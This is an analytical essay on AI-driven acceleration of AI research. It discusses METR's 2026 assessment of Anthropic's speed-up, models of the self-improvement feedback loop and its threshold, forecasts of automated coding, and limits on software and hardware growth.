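Anthropic also has some evidence on research judgement. Cunningham and colleagues report that when a researcher and a model each chose the next step in AI research, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 62.8%. So the models seem to be getting better at research, though not with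 every release. Neither test measures how many more useful discoveries the company makes.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the pace of progress inside a company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They had benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews.

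METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), on which the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

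That estimate depends on which models METR includes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's is higher because METR adds newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with other methods, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

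Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index, AECI, contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics. He would watch AECI most closely because coding skills matter more for starting the loop. That mix of tasks may also make AECI exaggerate how fast AI is improving at everything else. METR's reasons why AECI may have overestimated the acceleration include its focus on tasks with checkable answers and the possibility that Anthropic's progress in 2023–2025 was unusually slow.

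METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. If software accounted for 46% of earlier progress, as Tadepalli assumes for time horizons, and compute still contributes as much as before, software progress would have to be about 3.2 times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. If software efficiency used to triple each year, it would now be growing more than 30-fold a year. That is possible, but so large that it gives some reason to suspect that AECI overstates the change.

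METR guesses that about 80% of the present acceleration is due to AI. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, this could mean that AI added 0.8. The pace without AI would then be 1.2, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR calls the guess very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but wouldn't explain how long it has lasted.

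Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them around 12 times as productive on average. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

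Taken at face value, the polls suggest a strong loop, but METR considers them very weak evidence. If people supplied all research effort, doubling their productivity would exceed the 15% threshold as long as the newer model scored less than 4.5 ECI points above Mythos 5. If they supplied a third, the difference would have to be less than 1.5 points. But people answered the polls with little effort, and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast, for example, may spend most of the saved time waiting for chips.

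METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, chips or data that would clearly prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Mowshowitz says that before the assessment, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

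### Who checked whom

Anthropic started the process that led to METR's assessment. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that donations fund METR and that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic therefore had a financial interest in how the public saw its progress.

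Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80% guess. Anthropic told METR that this information was confidential and could accelerate other developers. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thinks publishing the causes of the acceleration would help others go faster. METR says the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. It adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so even full access would not have settled the matter.

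A twofold speed-up is also a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company plans stronger security and monitoring by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but put it at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of that report, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up was already above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

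These statements differ less than they seem, because nobody can measure the pace accurately enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's Ajeya Cotra interprets the later assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed its threshold. McCandlish promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

### Why a doubled pace doesn't end the sub-exponential phase

Anthropic's threshold is about the speed of progress, while the end of the sub-exponential phase depends on whether progress would keep getting faster with outside inputs fixed. A company can double its pace for years even if its loop is too weak to keep speeding up progress by itself.

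Suppose loop strength is 0.5 and growth in staff and chips alone would make software improve at a steady rate. A 1% improvement then leads to another 0.5%, then another 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. More generally, if loop strength is s and staff and chips keep growing steadily, software's growth rate eventually settles at 1/(1 − s) times what it would be without the loop.

| Loop strength | Long-run pace compared with no loop |
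|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 0.67 | 3 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |

A doubling is therefore about what we would expect from a loop strength of 0.56, the value implied by the 9% estimate. Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2 would give only a small long-run speed-up, so METR's finding is some evidence that his estimate is too low. It isn't decisive, because the table assumes that growth has settled, and a company can speed up temporarily by adopting tools all at once. A loop above the threshold could also double the pace before increasing it further.

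If outside inputs stopped growing, any loop with a strength below 1 would start to slow down. To see how soon the slowdown would be noticeable, suppose that AI help immediately doubles the pace of software progress, so that efficiency doubles every 3 months instead of every 6, and outside inputs then stay fixed. The table shows the later pace as a multiple of the original one.

| Time after the speed-up | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
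|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 12 months | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 24 months | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 36 months | 1.1 | 2.0 | 10.2 |

After a year, a measurement with METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would be consistent with all three loops. After two years, the difference between 1.3 and 4.3 would be easy to detect. But if p is 1.1, waiting that long would leave only months before most of the acceleration that the equation allows.

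On an index like ECI, where steady progress is a straight line, a one-time speed-up makes the line steeper from one point on. If the loop is below the threshold and outside inputs stop growing, the steeper line gradually flattens. If the acceleration is self-sustaining, the line curves upward, and each new model generation adds points faster than the last. METR's estimate compares the slopes before and after October 2025, so it can't by itself distinguish a single bend from the start of a curve. METR says its estimate may be too low, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have risen further recently.

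Even an upward curve would need a correction for outside inputs and for how companies use the AI they already have. For example, the share of OpenAI's research computing spent on running coding models rose 100-fold. A share can't exceed 100%, so it started at 1% or less. If it is now 10%, it can rise only another tenfold. Research may speed up a lot while a company moves its chips to AI agents, but once that shift is complete, further acceleration has to come from better models, better software or more chips.

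To tell whether the loop has left its sub-exponential phase, one can therefore check whether the gain in research per ECI point keeps rising after the company has finished adopting its tools. The loop has left that phase if the gain goes from 9% to 12% and then stays above 15% for several generations, with the returns to research still near 1. If the gain peaks and then falls, the speed-up was temporary, even if it was very large.

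Tests with a fixed goal make such a change easier to see. METR has looked for evidence in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Because the standard doesn't change, faster training is close to a direct measure of software efficiency. The question for the loop is whether AI agents keep finding improvements or soon run out. Cunningham and colleagues count running out early among the best arguments against an acceleration. They say people have often seen autonomous agents quickly reach diminishing returns when optimising algorithms, though mostly through informal observation. Even if agents succeed on the speedrun, the same improvements may not help at the scale of a leading model, where each test costs far more.

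## How long could the sub-exponential phase last?

The sub-exponential phase lasts until the loop raises capability to the level where the growth exponent p reaches 1. Most of the 2026 estimates of loop strength are below 1, so if they are right, capability has not yet reached that level.

The exponent p can rise because it depends on how much of the research AI systems do. In the earlier case with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, p is 0.6 when people do all the research and reaches 1 when a 1% improvement in software raises research effort by 0.8%.

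A self-improvement loop can reach p = 1 by itself, although its falling growth rate delays this. Power-law growth has no ceiling, so capability eventually reaches any given level, including the one where p is 1, if such a level exists.

### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose that p starts at 0.6 and rises by 0.05 with each doubling of software efficiency, and that the first doubling takes 6 months. If p is constant within each doubling, the next one takes 2^(1−p) times as long. With outside inputs fixed, the climb goes like this:

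| Doubling | p | Length in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 12.4 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 14.8 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 17.0 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 18.8 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 20.2 |
| All eight | | 107 |

The phase lasts almost nine years, and efficiency rises 256-fold. If p rose smoothly instead of in steps, the phase would last about 92 months. If growing outside inputs keep every doubling at 6 months, the same increase takes 48 months.

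With fixed inputs, the growth rate falls for as long as p is below 1, so growth is slowest when p reaches the threshold of 1. The ninth doubling takes 21 months, 3.5 times as long as the first. If p keeps rising by 0.05 per doubling, it takes another 12 years for the doubling time to return to 6 months. So the end of the sub-exponential phase would not look like the start of rapid growth, unless outside inputs had kept up the pace.

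The length is very sensitive to how fast p rises:

| Rise in p per doubling | Doublings needed | Rise in efficiency | Length with fixed inputs | Length if inputs keep each doubling at 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 4-fold | 14 months | 12 months |
| 0.1 | 4 | 16-fold | 35 months | 24 months |
| 0.05 | 8 | 256-fold | 107 months | 48 months |
| 0.025 | 16 | about 65,500-fold | 526 months | 96 months |

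Halving the rise in p per doubling doubles the number of doublings needed to reach the threshold, and with fixed inputs each extra doubling also takes longer than the ones before. If p rises smoothly, the doubling time at the threshold is about 2^(g²/2d) times the first doubling time, where g is the starting gap between p and 1 and d is the rise in p per doubling. Because the gap is squared, small errors in the starting value of p change the estimate a lot. With a rise of 0.05 per doubling, the phase lasts 77 months if p starts at 0.65 and 152 months if it starts at 0.55.

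Nobody has measured how fast p is rising or whether it is rising steadily. The best evidence that p is rising at all is that each new model generation seems to help AI companies more than the last.

Input growth shortens the phase most when it comes early, while the loop is weakest. If λ = 0.5, the pace of progress rises with the square root of outside inputs. Keeping every doubling at 6 months then requires inputs to grow about 2.8-fold in the first year, 2.1-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. If inputs stop growing after one year, the phase lasts 67 months. If they stop after two, it lasts 53 months, only 5 more than if they had kept growing as required until the end of the phase.

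### Does the climb reach the threshold?

The sub-exponential phase ends only if p reaches 1. In the case with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, even full automation with fixed chips leaves p at 0.9, so the phase never ends.

The sub-exponential phase can also be permanent if p keeps rising by ever smaller steps. For example, if each doubling halves the gap between p and 1, p rises from 0.6 to 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and so on, but never reaches 1. The doubling time would still level off at about 10 months, so growth would be practically exponential.

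METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model by Thomas Kwa in which the phase is permanent by construction. People do the research tasks that AI systems can't, and their work is always the bottleneck. If AI can do a share f of the tasks, software efficiency S follows

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is the human staff and C is computing power. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and to computing, and β is again the growing difficulty of research. The share f follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of C × S, and the constant v sets how quickly f responds.

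With staff and chips fixed, these equations give p = 1 − β + αvf. In Kwa's ranges, α is at most 0.35, v is at most 0.67 and β is at least 0.3. Even the most favourable values give a p of only 0.93 at full automation. At the midpoints of his ranges, p is about 0.38 now and would rise only to 0.42. Kwa excludes self-generated super-exponential growth to be conservative. He also leaves out research taste, the skill of choosing what to work on, and says progress could be faster if AI systems became far better at it than people.

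A loop can also cross the threshold and fall back, for example if growth accelerates only until AI has used up the improvements it is best at finding. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* excludes this case by defining a software intelligence explosion as one in which the growth rate keeps rising in proportion to the level of technology, however high that level gets. Cunningham and colleagues think that even a local acceleration would be notable. Someone living through one might not be able to tell it from a sustained acceleration for years.

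It is unclear which of these courses is most likely. Two of the economists who did that work list reasons an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data, chips for experiments and chips for training. But they don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and their METR note says they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### How long can the inputs keep growing?

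In the worked example, growing inputs shorten the phase from 107 months to 48, so the real length depends heavily on how long companies can keep adding chips, money and staff.

The most detailed study of a slowdown in computing is by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their model has two parts. METR's time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Software efficiency improves according to Jones's equation, but with computing for experiments in place of researchers. After a while, efficiency then grows at λ/β times the rate at which experimental compute grows. If training and experimental compute grow together, the result is

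growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. The horizon and OpenAI's research computing both grew at roughly steady rates up to 2025, which implies that γ was constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within a family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should therefore rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, or 95% after an adjustment for the balance between each model's size and its training data. The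 data cover about four orders of magnitude of compute, and the trend flattens somewhat at the top. The researchers call the results broadly consistent with the theory but not decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending on computing up to 2030. These imply that OpenAI's computing will grow at roughly its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. In the forecast, the slowdown delays a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and one at 80% reliability by seven years. The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

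The dates are probably too late. They come from extending the trend up to 2025, when the horizon was doubling about every seven months, and by spring 2026 the best systems were well ahead of it. OpenAI's plans may also have changed since. The proportional relationship is more useful, but it depends on the strong assumption that computing is the only research input. Under that assumption, AI labour can't speed up research at all, p stays at 1 − β, and a self-sustaining acceleration in software is impossible. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the forecast as valid only while computing is the bottleneck or until such an acceleration begins. The forecast is therefore best understood as an estimate of the effect of a slowdown if the loop remained weak.

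Kwa's model also includes a slowdown, but AI labour softens it. Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slows to 2-fold in 2030 and 1.25-fold by 2058. Human staff doubles each year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Progress stays fast after 2029 because automation keeps making the remaining human work more productive. A reply on the AI Futures Project's blog gives slower growth in computing power and staff as one reason forecasts of automation have a long tail of late dates, because if automation doesn't arrive during the years of fast growth, each later year brings less progress.

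Money sets a limit, because spending that triples every year rises 243-fold in five years. An industry that started at 0.5% of the economy would then have to spend more than the whole economy produces. Cheaper chips let computing grow faster than spending, but they can't indefinitely make up for spending that has stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite forthcoming work by Basil Halperin on the possibility that AI research will "run out of GDP" because productivity doesn't grow quickly enough to pay for it. If AI raised revenue or output enough, the economic loop would delay this limit.

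Power and building sites could run short before money does. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. Companies can't always build where they planned, but they can build elsewhere, so these figures don't measure how much total growth will slow.

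A company that started with 1,000 researchers and kept growing its research staff 2.4-fold a year, the rate in Tadepalli's calibration, would have about 80,000 researchers after five years. The number of people who can do this work well probably can't grow that fast for long, and the newest recruits would probably contribute less.

An end to growth in computing could also make software progress less valuable. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and training compute. If training compute is 100, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further adds nothing unless compute also grows. Capability would then stop growing even if p for software efficiency had passed 1. They also offer a more hopeful explanation for why so many past methods worked best at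 large scale. Companies were expanding their computing, so researchers had good reason to look for such methods. If the number of chips were fixed, researchers would look for other kinds of methods.

### What the forecasts assume about returns

Forecasts of automated AI research give some idea of how soon p could rise substantially, but the events they predict differ as much as the dates.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point where the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *AI 2027* put fully autonomous coding in 2027, and according to The Gentle Light, a later revision moved it to the early 2030s. Since then, the group's forecasts have moved earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's authors, shifted his median from late 2029 to mid-2028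 in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) makes the group's forecasts slightly earlier still.

The group used to forecast the Automated Coder milestone from METR's time horizon. The forecast depended heavily on how many more times the horizon would double with each increase in effective compute, which nobody could determine. In METR's note, Kwa points out that varying this one assumption could move the milestone from 2028 to 2049.

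The preferred measure in the newer update is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simplest version, the excess of uplift over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-2026, that puts the Automated Coder in the first half of 2028.

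The inputs are uncertain enough to move this date by years:

| Uplift today | Doubling time of the excess over 1 | Time until uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey) | 3.5 months | 9 months |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | 21 months |
| 1.04 (low end of METR's trial results) | 5 months | 44 months |

The AI Futures Project also extrapolates from the revenue of the leading AI company, and still uses the time horizon as a third method. All three methods give similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is only modest support, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledge that they may have unknowingly leaned towards their existing views. A separate check found that progress has been about 70–90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive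 in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

Kokotajlo's co-authors are more cautious. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gives a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he lowers to 60% and 80% to account for factors the model omits. Eli Lifland also sets his dates later than the model's, partly because training data may run short. With an earlier version, he forecast a similar milestone for 2030 although the model's output was December 2028, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows, so any slowdown by governments or the companies themselves would delay these milestones.

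OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Gentle Light reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls this an internal goal and says the company may miss it. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast because it may be meant to motivate staff and attract investors, and this one includes no stated view on returns. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

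Kwa's model is slower. Its median date for 99% automation of AI research is in 2032, several years after coding is automated in a typical AI Futures forecast. In most simulations, software efficiency rises at least a thousandfold by 2035, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times what it is today. The date depends mostly on how fast research gets harder and how much capability it takes to automate more tasks. Even with a β of 0.9, which means very steeply falling returns, the date only moves to 2034. Kwa worked on the model for about 15 hours and doesn't put much weight on exact dates, but he thinks any reasonable model gives superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it down.

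### Automation and the threshold can be years apart

None of these dates is an estimate of when p passes 1. In Kwa's model, AI does 99% of the research in 2032, but p never passes 1. Software efficiency still grows very quickly because staff and computing keep growing and existing automation makes research much more productive. But if staff and chips stopped growing, each doubling of efficiency would take about 1.5 times as long as the last, at the midpoints of his ranges.

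The AI Futures Project's uplift figures can also be compared with the threshold of Cunningham and colleagues, which requires each extra ECI point to raise research effort by at least 15%. The group puts current growth at 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month. With Kokotajlo's doubling time of 5 months, an extra point now raises coding uplift by about 5.5%. This increase grows with uplift, but only to about 10.5% when uplift reaches 20. With the faster doubling time of 3.5 months, it is about 15% at an uplift of 20, almost exactly the threshold.

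These percentages also apply only to coding. If coding contributes a third of research effort and follows a simple power law, a 20-fold coding uplift multiplies total effort only 2.7-fold, and the gain per point is a third as large. On this calculation, an Automated Coder could arrive in 2028 while the loop is still clearly sub-exponential.

The group itself expects faster progress. According to a footnote in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, its fuller model suggests that progress will look exponential for some time and become super-exponential as the Automated Coder approaches. One reason is that the model's automation curve can reach 100%, whereas Kwa's only approaches it, so people always remain a bottleneck in Kwa's model. Another is that the AI Futures model includes research taste, which lets AI systems improve the direction of research as well as its speed. Preliminary results from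 P-Zero Research put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers. The disagreement about returns therefore depends largely on whether AI can take over the last human tasks and how much research taste contributes to progress, and records of past progress provide little evidence about either.

The group also expects the steps after automated coding to take time. Its model now simulates the training runs needed to turn better algorithms into better AI models, which makes the later stages somewhat slower. The next milestone is an AI system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. Halstead gives a 25% chance that unmodelled delays put at least six months between the Automated Coder and this system. The upper limits he considers for that gap range from two years to no limit.

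In an August 2025 survey reported by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) gave 8%. Clark's 60% for a system that can build its own successor is much higher. Part of the gap may be due to rapid AI progress in the nine months between the two forecasts, but they also concern different things. Someone could consistently accept both, expecting automation by 2028 and only a moderate change in pace. A threefold speed-up, like the doubled pace at Anthropic, wouldn't by itself show that p had passed 1.

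### Why measuring p today isn't enough

Better measurements could show whether p is above or below 1 now, but not how long it will stay there. In the worked example, the first three doublings take 24.0 months. If p stayed at 0.6 forever, they would take 24.4 months. No existing measure of AI progress could distinguish these two loops after two years, even though only the first ever crosses the threshold. The difference is obvious by the eighth doubling, which takes 20 months in the worked example and 42 months if p stays at 0.6.

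Ord shows that the problem goes deeper than measurement error. Write the speed of improvement as any function of capability, dA/dt = f(A). The time capability takes to go from its starting level A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

As long as f stays positive, there is a singularity if and only if this integral is finite. That depends on f at every level of capability up to infinity, but measurements cover only the levels AI has already passed through. Slow growth over a finite range of capability adds only a finite amount of time, so faster growth later can still make the total finite, and fast growth over a finite range doesn't guarantee anything about growth beyond it.

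Even perfect data on past growth wouldn't help predict whether p will change. Two loops could both have a p of 1.2 while capability rises a thousandfold. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the thousandfold rise takes 35 months, and the two records are identical. Then p falls to 0.8 in one loop and stays at 1.2 in the other. Less than 12 months later, the loop that stayed at 1.2 reaches its singularity. By then, capability in the other loop has risen another 32-fold and its growth rate has halved.

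Tadepalli can draw conclusions about the long run because his model assumes that capability and efficiency respond to technology with constant elasticities. Ord's argument implies that such conclusions require some assumption of this kind. Without one, a measured elasticity is only limited evidence for an explosion if it is above 1, or against one if it is below 1. Ord recommends also looking at how the elasticity has been changing, and at how quickly and how far generation times can fall. The length of the sub-exponential phase depends at least as much on how p changes as on its present value. A loop that starts at p = 0.6 and gains 0.1 per doubling reaches the threshold in 35 months with fixed inputs, while one that starts at 0.8 and gains 0.01 per doubling needs 20 doublings, which take about 28 years.

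## Does a longer phase make a rapid explosion less likely?

The longer the loop stays below p = 1, the more of the possible improvements it will have made before it crosses, and the fewer remain for an explosion. But the stock of chips also grows during a long phase, so progress after a late crossing could start much faster. A long phase can therefore make a crossing less likely without slowing any explosion that follows.

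### How much room is there for improvement?

An explosion can fit several years of progress into one year only if software can still improve by that much. Forethought estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, with a fixed stock of chips, three years of progress would require a thousandfold improvement in software, and ten years would require a ten-billionfold improvement.

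Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates the room for improvement in software, chip technology and chip production. It sets aside regulation and other human constraints, so progress could stop well short of the limits it estimates.

| Source of progress | Room for improvement | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | about a trillionfold | Efficiency of human learning, and guesses about how far AI could surpass it |
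| Better chips, present technology | about 200-fold | Epoch AI's estimate of energy efficiency |
| Better chips, any conventional technology | about 3 million-fold | Landauer's limit, the least energy that erasing one bit can take |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | about 300,000-fold | 100 times AI's present share of electricity, and 3,000 times the energy supply |
| More chips, with all the Sun's energy | a further billionfold | Solar power in space |

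Only the first row limits a software intelligence explosion, which runs on existing chips. The other rows matter for the slower economic loop.

The estimate for software starts from a comparison with human learning. A person's lifetime of learning takes the brain about 10^24 calculations, and Forethought assumes a future GPT-6 would need 10^29. If each calculation were equally useful, the model would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person.

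Software could also surpass the brain. In the simulation paper that Forethought published in August 2025, Davidson and Houlden list seven possible gains. For example, the brain has far more connections than a lifetime of experience can train well, and correcting that imbalance might bring a 10-fold to 100,000-fold gain. Better learning material might add 3-fold to 300-fold, and a better learning algorithm 3-fold to 30-fold. Multiplying all seven gains gives between 4 and 14 powers of ten. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of the range to 10 because they think 14 seems extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 5 powers of ten between GPT-6 and the brain gives a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

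These figures far exceed anything in the historical record. Davidson and Houlden report that training a model like GPT-2 became a hundred times more efficient in three years, and that Epoch AI found no examples of much bigger gains over any period.

Ord lists other ceilings, some of which an explosion could reach much sooner. Even the best possible neural network may fall far short of what a different kind of algorithm could do with the same computing power. A perfect reasoner would still have to run experiments to learn about the world, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. Ord points out that an explosion could end before reaching the limits of intelligence, and that different explosions could end at different levels.

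### What a long phase uses up

The table shows how much the remaining room matters for the earlier loop with p = 1.2, assuming that its first doubling after the crossing takes 6 months. The loop accelerates until software reaches its ceiling, then stops, so its fastest year is the last one before the ceiling. The table compares progress in that year with the original pace of two doublings a year.

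| Room left at the crossing | Years of progress in the fastest year | Length of the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold | 2.6 | 7 weeks |
| A millionfold | 5.9 | 2 weeks |
| A billionfold | 10 | 3 days |
| A trillionfold | 15 | under a day |

The last two rows are probably too high, since a minimum generation time would rule out doublings that short.

If software efficiency triples each year during the sub-exponential phase, it improves a thousandfold, or one row of the table, every 6.3 years. If there is room for a trillionfold improvement at the start, a ten-year phase would leave room for a 17-millionfold one, and the fastest year would then contain about 7.6 years of progress instead of 15. If there is room for only a billionfold improvement at the start, the same phase would reduce the progress in the fastest year from 10 years' worth to 3.7. A ten-year phase can therefore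 cut the size of an explosion by roughly half or more, but it is not enough to rule one out unless the ceiling is much lower than Forethought thinks.

The loop can also reach the ceiling before it reaches the threshold. If the ceiling is a trillionfold improvement, the loop has about 40 doublings before it gets there, so a p that starts at 0.6 has to rise by at least 0.01 per doubling to reach 1 first. In Kwa's model for METR, p never exceeds 1, but software efficiency still rises between a thousandfold and a hundred-millionfold by 2035. A loop like that could get much of the way to the ceiling without ever accelerating by itself.

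Easy discoveries may run out long before software reaches its limit. In Davidson and Houlden's estimate, the returns to research, r, fall steadily and reach zero at that limit. If r starts at 1.7, it drops below 1 after about four tenfold improvements, which take about eight years at their assumed pace. But the steady decline is a guess. They say returns could worsen much sooner, or stay near their present value until software is within a factor of ten of its limit.

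A long phase also makes it more likely that outside inputs will slow down before the loop can do without them. In Whitfill and colleagues' model of computing and time horizons, software progress adjusts within months to a change in the growth of computing, so a chip shortage would soon slow software too. The result is the same with human researchers added to the model if hiring slows along with computing. p would then take longer to reach 1, leaving more time for something else to stop its rise.

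Governments or companies could stop a rapid explosion. Ord mentions limits on how much capability may increase per month, compulsory pauses when AI systems reach certain levels, and bans on some approaches to recursive self-improvement. A longer phase gives governments and companies more time to agree on such rules, but it makes an explosion less likely only if they use that time.

### More chips at the crossing

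The argument that a late explosion would be faster predates today's AI systems. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) discusses a common argument that cheap computing power would lead to human-level AI within about two decades, and considers what would happen if hardware became cheap but the software took much longer.

In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg argues that an intelligence explosion would be more gradual if it began early. Early human-level AI would need nearly all the hardware its developers could afford. They couldn't run many copies of it, so at first the explosion could go no faster than hardware improved. If the software arrived late, much better hardware would let developers immediately run many copies, or faster and larger versions. Sandberg calls this surplus computing power a "hardware overhang", and finds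 it hard to argue coherently for an explosion that is both late and smooth.

The growth equation gives a rough size for this effect. The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If full automation of research comes five years later, a company whose stock grows at that rate will have about 390 times as many chips. With λ = 0.5, the same software then improves about 20 times as fast. If growth drops to 25% a year after the first two years, the company will have about 21 times as many chips, and software will improve 4.6 times as fast. Slower growth in the chip supply therefore reduces the overhang but doesn't eliminate it, because the chips already built can still be used.

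This calculation assumes that AI contributes almost nothing to research until the crossing. In a sub-exponential phase, AI systems already do some of the research and use new chips as they arrive. Much of the gain from extra chips and many of the easy discoveries therefore come before the crossing. An overhang on Sandberg's scale would require one missing idea that suddenly makes existing chips far more useful.

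Sandberg thought this likely in 2010 because a billionfold growth in hardware capacity since 1970 had not brought an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. He concluded that progress had to wait for rare insights and for experiments that researchers must run one after another. Since then, AI has improved in step with the computing used to train it, which makes the argument less convincing for present systems. The argument could still apply if these systems turn out to lack something important, such as the ability to keep learning after training, and researchers discover how to add it only after hardware capacity has grown for years.

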